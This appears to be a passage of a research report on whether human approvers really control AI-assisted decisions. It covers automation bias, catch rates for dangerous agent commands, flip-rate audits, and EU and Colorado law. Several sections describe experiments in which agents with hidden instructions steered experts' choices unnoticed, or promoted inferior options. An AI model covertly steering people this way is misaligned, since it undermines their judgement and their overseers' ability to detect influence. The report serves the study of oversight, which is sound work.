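Some researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments on AI systems that help people analyse data. Nine found automation bias. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks like those in their own work. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did show the bias on familiar tasks, it was much weaker.

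This is a good reason not to apply the 13.6 per cent from Anthropic's study to engineers working on their own code. But 13 experiments are too few to settle the question, and their tasks also differed in difficulty. Even the most experienced radiologists, doing a familiar task, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but experience made no difference among the physicians classifying heart sounds. Expertise probably helps, but the catch rate still needs to be measured.

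Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

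In the easier rounds with AI advice, civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18 per cent for civilians and 8 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets had studied military uses of AI, but the experiment can't show that this training made the difference. They may have differed from the civilians in other ways, and they took part in 2025, three years after the civilians.

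Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates the problem, because the figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to switch. The researchers counted advice as followed only if somebody switched to it, and the number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

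Other experiments give clearer examples of people refusing good advice. In the first block of heart sounds, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the physicians 81 per cent, so the physicians would have done better to accept every recommendation. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21 per cent of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical rule about emissions.

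One cause of such refusals is algorithm aversion. According to Beck and colleagues' summary, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than humans overall. An acceptor who has just caught an error may therefore become too strict for a while. A firm that tracks only the catch rate would see this as an improvement.

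Schlicker and colleagues compare their results with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. The meta-analysis found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Adding a human acceptor to an accurate model can therefore make decisions worse. An organisation may still want that person to catch rare disasters or take responsibility, but it should check that they stop enough bad proposals to make up for the good ones they refuse.

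### Explanations can make approval easier

Designers often add reasons to a recommendation so that people can check it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 people screen 48 ideas from a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were not. Some screeners worked alone, some saw an AI's verdict of pass or fail, and some saw the verdict with written reasons.

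Across 3,002 decisions, people who saw the AI's verdicts were 19 per cent more likely to agree with them, especially when the AI rejected an idea. People who had the AI's verdicts, with or without its reasons, made better decisions than people working alone. Adding the reasons made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions. Lane and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent, which suggests that they took coherent reasoning as a sign that the verdict was correct.

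A newer version of the research is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the AI's verdicts improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons made screeners especially likely to follow the AI's rejections, including those of ideas that an expert panel thought should go forward. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that screeners in both groups that saw the AI's verdicts agreed with them roughly 75 per cent of the time overall. People who worked alone agreed with the AI's unseen verdicts 54 per cent of the time, so much of the agreement in the other groups would have happened anyway.

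The standard here was the opinion of four experts, who can be wrong about a new idea, so the screeners' "errors" are less certain than a missed tumour or a deleted database. But other research has found similar effects. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. In an online experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations written by AI were more persuasive than honest ones.

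An explanation is more useful if it gives the acceptor something to check. An acceptor can confirm "the licence expires in March, see page 2" in seconds, but "this applicant shows strong leadership" is easy to believe and hard to test. Pointing out a specific flaw also helps, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries. Before adding explanations, an organisation should test whether they help its acceptors catch more bad proposals or just lead them to approve more proposals overall.

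### Which remedies work

Making fewer requests should help, since Anthropic's testers stopped more dangerous commands early in a session. But even then they missed about five in six, so fewer requests alone won't make approval reliable. Combining many small requests into one plan may get more attention, judging by the 39 per cent refusal rate, but one dangerous step can go unnoticed among 20 harmless ones. A sensible compromise is for the user to approve the plan and for the system to ask again only about steps that the plan didn't mention or that can't be undone.

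Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. As a result, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Where a missed error does more harm than a wrongful refusal, it is better to let people refuse with one click and have someone else supply the correction.

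The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to form a view before seeing the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite experiments in which people who did so relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. But among the physicians, those who classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer gave the right final answer 52 per cent of the time in the last block, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this difference doesn't establish that the method does harm, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

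The physicians who answered first often had the right answer and then gave it up. Requiring an independent judgement is therefore not enough if the person can quietly replace it. An organisation could record the first answer and send disagreements with the AI to a second person, who sees both answers without knowing which is the AI's. This takes more time, so it suits decisions like diagnoses better than hundreds of daily commands. The organisation can also compare the recorded answers with the outcomes later to find out whether its staff or the AI was right more often.

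Planting errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate during normal work. The software must prevent an approved error from taking effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the request. The errors should also resemble the ones the proposer makes, including those that break a rule without looking odd. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of around 14 per cent, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Showing ten errors to each member of a ten-person team would therefore give a useful figure for the team but not for each person. The organisation also needs to mix in proposals it knows are good, as METR did with its software maintainers, so that people can't score well by refusing everything.

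It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the later figures. But participants had to spot the early errors themselves. Telling people what they missed might work better. An organisation could test this by giving feedback to half its staff and comparing the two groups' catch rates on the next set of planted errors.

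The strongest numerical evidence is for handing routine checks to a classifier, which caught 89 per cent of dangerous actions, compared with 13.6 per cent for human approvers. It works well for frequent actions with known kinds of danger, because a classifier doesn't get tired. It also leaves people with far less to read. If a model proposed 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, a classifier with the rates Anthropic reports would block about four safe actions and probably both dangerous ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about six instead of 1,000, and about a third of them would be dangerous.

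However, nobody would review the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. To estimate how many there are, the organisation could have somebody carefully review a random sample of allowed actions, and plant dangerous ones to test both the classifier and the staff. It could also ask users what they intended, since they know that best. A question such as "Did you mean to delete the remote copies too?" would be more useful than another request to approve a command, because the earlier version of Claude Code's classifier often detected a danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

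## Testing whether the model is in fact deciding

Planted errors can test an acceptor only where a proposal can be wrong. Many decisions are choices between reasonable options, such as two ways of measuring a farm's productivity, and a person who always takes the model's option makes no mistakes to count. An organisation can still find out who is making these choices by varying what the model recommends and checking whether people's decisions change with it.

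### From agreement to the flip rate

Suppose two refund departments each agree with their model in about 90 per cent of cases. In the first, employees decide every case without seeing the model's draft. They and the model are each right 95 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, so they agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of the time. In the second, employees approve the draft unread in 80 per cent of cases and toss a coin in the rest, so they agree with the model 90 per cent of the time. The agreement rates are almost the same, even though the model has no influence in the first department and decides four cases out of five in the second.

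Agreement can't distinguish the two departments because the model and the employee both tend to favour good options. Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin toss sets which option the model favours, then on average that option is no better than its rival, and the cases where the model favours it are no different from the others. Apart from chance, any difference in what people choose must come from which option the model favours.

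The *flip rate* is how much the chance of choosing an option changes when a coin toss makes the model favour it instead of its rival:

flip rate = share choosing A when the model favours A − share choosing A when the model favours B

If people follow the assigned preference 86 per cent of the time, whichever way the coin lands, they choose A 86 per cent of the time when the model favours A and 14 per cent of the time when it favours B. The flip rate is therefore 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. People who ignored the model would match the coin half the time and have a flip rate of zero.

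The 86 per cent includes people who would have picked the favoured option anyway. Suppose 72 of 100 decisions follow the coin and the other 28 would turn out the same regardless. The coin matches half of those 28 by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86. So the flip rate is the share of decisions that the model's preference settled, as long as nobody chooses an option just because the model opposes it.

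The calculation also works when one option is more popular. If 95 per cent of people choose A when the model favours it, and 60 per cent still do when the model favours B, the flip rate is 35 percentage points. The flip rate is about as direct a measure of real authority as an organisation can get, but it doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. For example, someone who considers two file formats equally good loses nothing by taking the model's suggestion.

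### A trial with 50 analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert working with an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. In this view, the agent writes the code and gives advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused what.

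The analysts studied an advisory service run by an invented farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of its members had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent to be worth extending, but the board hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation:

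- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating cost;
- compare how farms changed after joining, or compare farms directly and adjust for other differences between them;
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms, or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to those that produce more.

Both options were defensible each time. Each choice could also move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The choices could therefore determine whether the service passed the board's test.

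Participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option a participant's agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes the agent's hidden instructions, which were to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that the agent had these instructions.

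| Effect of the agent's assigned preference | Size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical choices (the flip rate) | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Recommending roll-out or discontinuation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the preference made no difference. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, and the p-values for the first two effects are well below that. When participants had already taken a side, they switched 60 per cent of the time if the agent disagreed, which implies that they switched only about 7 per cent of the time if it agreed.

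The effect on the final recommendation wasn't statistically significant. With so few participants, a result of 17 points is consistent with both no effect and an effect of about 35 points. But the agent had probably already influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted whether each analyst would recommend roll-out or discontinuation using only the preferences that the coin had assigned for those choices. Their predictions were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the end, most analysts probably had an estimate clearly above or below the board's threshold, so there was little left to decide. An organisation that reserves only the final recommendation for a person may therefore leave the more important choices open to the agent's influence.

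According to KIberblick, the agent influenced participants by presenting the case for only one option, and didn't need to deceive them. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 77 per cent of the decisions, it stated its side before the participant had taken one. In 39 per cent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Why asking people doesn't work

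After the task, 52 per cent of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

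The participants weren't necessarily being dishonest. A person who hears a good argument and accepts it may reasonably regard the conclusion as their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. But many participants would have found the opposite argument equally convincing if the coin had landed the other way. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

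People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. Those prices swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted it, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement.

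Satisfaction surveys are no better at detecting influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. This raised the share of people who preferred that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. Still, 76 to 87 per cent of the people who consulted these advisers called them helpful. The neutral adviser scored higher, at 87 to 98 per cent, but a firm that saw only a rating of 80 per cent would have no reason to suspect a problem.

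### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial is strong evidence that an agent can settle experts' judgement calls, but weaker evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary work. Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to take a side, and an agent without that instruction might mention both options or argue less firmly. They also ran the agent without an assigned side to see whether it had preferences of its own, and it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Its preferences are therefore consistent, but the trial didn't measure how firmly it argues for them when it hasn't been told to take a side.

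The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data about a subject that was new to the participants. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them, and notes that this task had low stakes and little to do with values. An analyst with 20 years in agriculture and a reputation to protect might have been harder to influence.

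IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some reason to think there is one. In that study, 20 professionals worked on a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less and scrutinise the agent's work.

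Herdagdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers who have seen some of their results can choose the analysis that makes those results look strongest. An effect of 72 points would probably appear under any sensible analysis, but the late registration is another reason to be cautious about the 17 points.

The effect was about as large in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where the AI's labels made an 81-point difference to which race was the majority among the people picked for high-status jobs. In both experiments the options were about equally good, so people had little reason to resist the AI.

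Using the agent had benefits too. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those by AI users. The analysts without AI took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for AI users. This comparison is much less reliable than the rest of the trial, because the 11 chose to work without AI and may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The numbers are also small, with about six flawed analyses among those done without AI and three among those done with it. Still, luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the benefit is real, banning the agent would be a bad remedy, because the cooperative would get its own analyst's judgement along with many more coding errors. The cooperative would do better to let the agent write the code but not make the judgement calls.

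### The same preference in many organisations

A popular model brings the same preferences to every organisation that uses it, whereas a person who follows a colleague's preference affects one decision. Suppose ten organisations each have an analyst choosing between A and B, and without AI each analyst is equally likely to choose either. The chance that all ten choose A is about 1 in 1,000. If they all use a model that favours A, and each follows it 86 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 22 per cent. A regulator who received ten matching reports would think the question was settled, even though the reports reflected one model's preference far more than ten independent judgements. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

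Switching to another company's model may not help. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which Cody Collier asked 65 models, made by 30 companies, everyday questions and collected almost 128,000 answers. Asked what to study, the models answered computer science 90 per cent of the time. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98 per cent named an index fund. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer produced the same second answer. The questions included no background about the user, and Collier found that specific details about someone's situation did change the advice. An organisation that gives a model its own data should therefore get less standard recommendations.

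When everyone gets the same advice, a mistake in it reaches everyone at once, though uniform advice can be sound, as an index fund is for many people. Lasser calls this uniformity a decision "monoculture" prone to catastrophic failure, but also suggests that a company could use it to steer thousands of small decisions while leaving each employee free to choose. The company would write its values into the system prompt, the standing instructions its agents receive. The person who writes the prompt would then hold much of the authority that the company's rules give to its employees, so auditors should ask to see it.

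### Clerks, insurance doctors and judges

Public institutions and insurers used algorithms to propose decisions long before language models were common, and the people with the right to refuse have behaved very differently. In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that put unemployed people into three categories. Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance* explains that the category determined which help they could get, such as job placement or vocational training. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes a computer-based interview in which a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 predetermined answers. An algorithm scored people using their answers and other data, and put 2 per cent of them in the first category, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

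Clerks could change the category, but AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The algorithm may have been nearly always right, but the system had few ways to reveal its errors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and denied them a right of appeal, so a clerk who left a wrong category in place was unlikely to hear about it again. The figure may also understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who helps someone choose among 22 answers can affect the score before the algorithm produces a category.

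Evidence from the American health insurer Cigna concerns how long doctors spent on each denial. Its algorithm flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match what the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Becker's summary of the investigation, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, reports that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total. It also reports that the system didn't require them to open the patient's file.

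Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this is much better evidence than a low override rate that the doctors weren't deciding individual cases. It doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Cigna said it created the system to speed up the approval of certain routine claims, and a simple rule can get many of those right. But in that case the people who wrote the rule made the decisions, and the doctors only signed them. Even a few minutes can be too short for a review. A follow-up investigation republished by PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for public health insurance, describes performance dashboards that allowed four minutes for each request to approve expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that this wasn't enough time to do a good job.

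Judges have been much more willing to depart from an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. The scores influenced sentencing, with high-scoring defendants receiving longer sentences and low-scoring defendants shorter ones. But judges regularly gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores suggested, and appeared to use the scores less over time.

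In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score before deciding on a defendant's release. Seeing the score made little overall difference to the decisions. The experiment varied whether the judge saw the score, not what the score recommended, so it didn't measure a flip rate. If the score usually matched what the judge would have done anyway, even a very deferential judge would have shown little change.

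Explanations for why judges behaved differently are partly guesswork, but judges had advantages that the Polish clerks and the Cigna doctors lacked. They heard from the defendant's lawyer, had years of practice at making the same decision alone, and didn't need a supervisor's approval to disagree. Giving someone a right to override, as Poland did, isn't enough, but organisations can also copy some of these conditions.

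### An audit in four parts

An organisation can test its own arrangement by combining four measurements, each of which makes up for weaknesses in the others.

The most informative test is to randomise which option the model recommends, but this is ethical only where both options are acceptable. It would be wrong, for example, to randomise whether a model recommends refusing a sick person treatment. The hiring firm can run the test on applicants whose scores differ by a couple of points, because it can't reliably distinguish them. It can pair such applicants, have the software recommend one of each pair at random, and count how often the manager picks that one. The firm should tell its managers beforehand that it sometimes varies recommendations as a test, without revealing which ones.

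With 200 of these choices, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 10 to 14 percentage points, and wider if a few managers made most of them. A firm that fills 20 posts a year makes too few final offers, so it would have to run the test on invitations to interview. The firm also has to decide what to randomise. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that keep each person in one condition from trials that randomise cases individually or in blocks. Randomising each case needs fewer people. However, if managers are likely to notice odd recommendations, blocks are safer, because noticing one may make a manager trust the next one less.

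An organisation can use blind decisions where randomising the advice would be wrong. It has a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's proposal, or withholds the proposal from the person who usually decides whether to accept it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that gave clinicians AI advice on all their cases except one, chosen at random. A refund department could hide the model's proposal in one case out of 20.

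Suppose employees reach the same answer as the model in 82 per cent of cases when they can't see its draft, and in 96 per cent when they can. Seeing the draft then cuts disagreement from 18 per cent of cases to 4 per cent. If it never makes anyone disagree who would otherwise have agreed, employees switch to the model's answer in 14 of every 18 cases where they would have disagreed, or 78 per cent. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this, because most agreement comes from easy cases.

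Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, since software usually records it already. The organisation should time a few careful reviews to estimate how quickly a proper review can be done, then count how many decisions were faster than that. An average can mislead, because someone may read half the cases closely and approve the other half in a batch. A decision made in two seconds didn't involve reading the file, but a ten-minute decision doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, because they may have spent part of that time on something else.

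Finally, the organisation should check whether each override was right, preferably using a reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the model. Suppose the department's model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Employees override it 40 times, and the reviewer finds that 24 of these overrides were right. Random overrides would be right only about 10 per cent of the time, so the employees' rate of 60 per cent shows that they have knowledge that the model lacks. But they also left 76 wrong drafts in place, which the department can discover only by also reviewing a sample of accepted drafts.

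Some overrides won't fit either category. In Virginia, a judge who was lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old may have accepted a greater risk of reoffending in the belief that young people deserved another chance. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and this leniency was part of the reason. Whether it was a mistake depends on the purpose of sentencing. An organisation that finds a similar pattern should decide whether it shares the priority behind the overrides. If it does, it should change the model's instructions instead of relying on people to keep overriding the model.

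### Asking for both sides

The agent in Anthropic's trial made a case for only one option. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest having the agent make the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's opinion first, though evidence on whether forming a view first helps is mixed. Users can already request either themselves. Turner recommends a standing instruction for the agent to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

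The trial didn't test any of these ideas. The best indirect evidence comes from the search experiment by Epstein and colleagues, in which warnings reduced the effect of biased rankings, while alternating between pages that favoured each candidate removed it. A reader who sees two good arguments at least knows there is a choice to make, and many of the analysts may not have realised there was one.

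There are two reasons to expect less from a model that writes both cases. It may write a better case for the option it would otherwise recommend, and the balance is harder to check than a count of web pages. Software can randomise which case comes first and remove any closing recommendation, but a weak argument for the other side would still tilt the decision. The method can also make a bad option look respectable. One of the inferior options in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues was a product that didn't exist, so there was no good reason to argue for it. Asking for both sides therefore suits choices between defensible options better than claims that somebody can check. An organisation can test whether the method works by comparing the flip rate under one-sided and two-sided advice.

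### Using independent analyses

Another remedy is to run the whole analysis more than once. Repeating it with the same agent adds little when that agent makes the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. Models from other companies may also tend to make those choices.

Variety is easier to produce deliberately. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and found that they reported different and often opposing conclusions from the same data and question. The agents reproduced much of the variation found among human researchers. Using several personas can show how far a conclusion depends on the analyst, but an organisation that runs ten and keeps the answer it likes has made matters worse.

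The written conclusion needs a separate check. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to look for the defensible approach that best fitted a hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, but one agent's verdict on the hypothesis did. In one run, that agent stretched its threshold for what counted as evidence. An acceptor can guard against this by deciding beforehand which estimates would support which conclusion, then applying that rule to the numbers without reading the agent's summary.

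For the farming cooperative, the simplest approach would be to run every combination of the four choices. Each choice has two options, so there are 16 combinations, which an agent can compute quickly. If 15 of the 16 estimates are above 4 per cent, the agent's choices hardly matter and the board can roll out the service. If only half are, the analyst should find out which choice accounts for the difference. If it is the definition of productivity, the board has to decide whether it cares about yield per hectare or yield per dollar, because no statistical method can answer that.

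This works only if the list of choices is complete. An agent that drops farms with missing records without reporting it has made a fifth choice, and all 16 estimates will share it. Before the agent starts, somebody who hasn't seen its plan should write down the choices they expect it to face, then afterwards check the code for any that the agent's list omits.

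## Meeting the legal tests for a human decision

Even after a firm has measured how strongly a model influences its managers, it still has to find out whether their choices legally count as human decisions. The answer affects what the firm owes the people it turns down, such as an explanation or a human review. Five sets of rules set different tests for what counts.

| Rules | When they apply | Date |
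|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Article 22 | The decision is based solely on automated processing | In force since 25 May 2018 |
| UK data protection, Articles 22A to 22D | The decision had no meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's automated decision law | The output materially influences the decision | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
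| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system is high-risk, whoever makes the decision | First set for 2 August 2026, with a proposal for delay |

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

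In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a firm to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

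The court worked through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this term broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, so this condition was met.
3. The decision must significantly affect the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

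The court concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the woman could not demand that SCHUFA explain the automated decision, and the lender would not have the information to explain it. In effect, the court treated the proposer as the decision maker because the acceptor rarely departed from its proposals.

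The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". It relied on a finding about people with low scores, not about how often lenders agreed with SCHUFA overall. That is sensible, because a lender might reject half of its high-scoring applicants for other reasons and still reject every low-scoring one. But a lender that carefully checked every applicant's income would also reject most people with low scores. A high refusal rate alone therefore can't show that the score caused the refusals, for the same reason that agreement can't measure influence.

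In the hiring example, the 190 applicants below the cut-off have a strong case under Article 22 even without SCHUFA, because software rejected them and nobody read their applications. The exception for contracts probably won't help the firm, because a person can read 200 applications. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer may need to sift applications automatically when it receives tens of thousands.

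Whether the score decides the outcome for the nine people on the shortlist who don't get the job depends on how the manager uses the list. It does if the manager only ever interviews the first name, but not if the manager reads all ten files and often hires someone from the lower half. SCHUFA concerned a score from an outside company, so its reasoning fits best where the firm buys the ranking from a vendor. The vendor may then have duties to the applicants as well.

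Two later rulings developed the test. Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had held that Article 22 didn't apply because employment advisers had the final say. The higher court sent the case back because whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the score determined what the advisers did. It would have been worth asking the same question about the Polish clerks.

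In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the two interests. An applicant ranked 140th could therefore ask what in her application put her there, and it would not be adequate to tell her only that she had received a lower score.

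### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which the governor signed in May 2026 to replace a 2024 law that never took effect, starts from the opposite assumption. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the act covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The output must also materially influence the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A model's output can meet this test even when a person makes the final choice.

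The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an employer's software is presumed to have materially influenced a hiring decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed this output "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption only with evidence.

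The trigger changed during drafting. According to the law firm Seyfarth, an earlier proposal covered outputs that the decision maker reviewed, or that screened what the decision maker saw, if they were consistent with the outcome. The passages Staney quotes from the adopted rule do not require this consistency. The list of evidence that can help the employer now includes a decision that went against the output.

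That list also includes evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out their own review;
- had enough expertise in the subject.

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one version of the earlier proposal also required the outcome to be consistent with the other information. A manager who read every file and then hired the top-ranked applicant despite an expired licence would not have met this requirement.

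The adopted rules include an example similar to the one in this report. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

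The firm could keep a dated note for the ten people on the shortlist, recording which files the manager read, how long this took and why the manager preferred one person. At 15 minutes a file, the reading would take two and a half hours. The firm couldn't write such a note for the other 190 applicants, because nobody reviewed their applications. It would have to read those too, which would take about 48 hours at the same pace, or accept that the law covers its treatment of those applicants. Hiding the scores from the manager wouldn't change this, since the model would still have determined who was on the shortlist.

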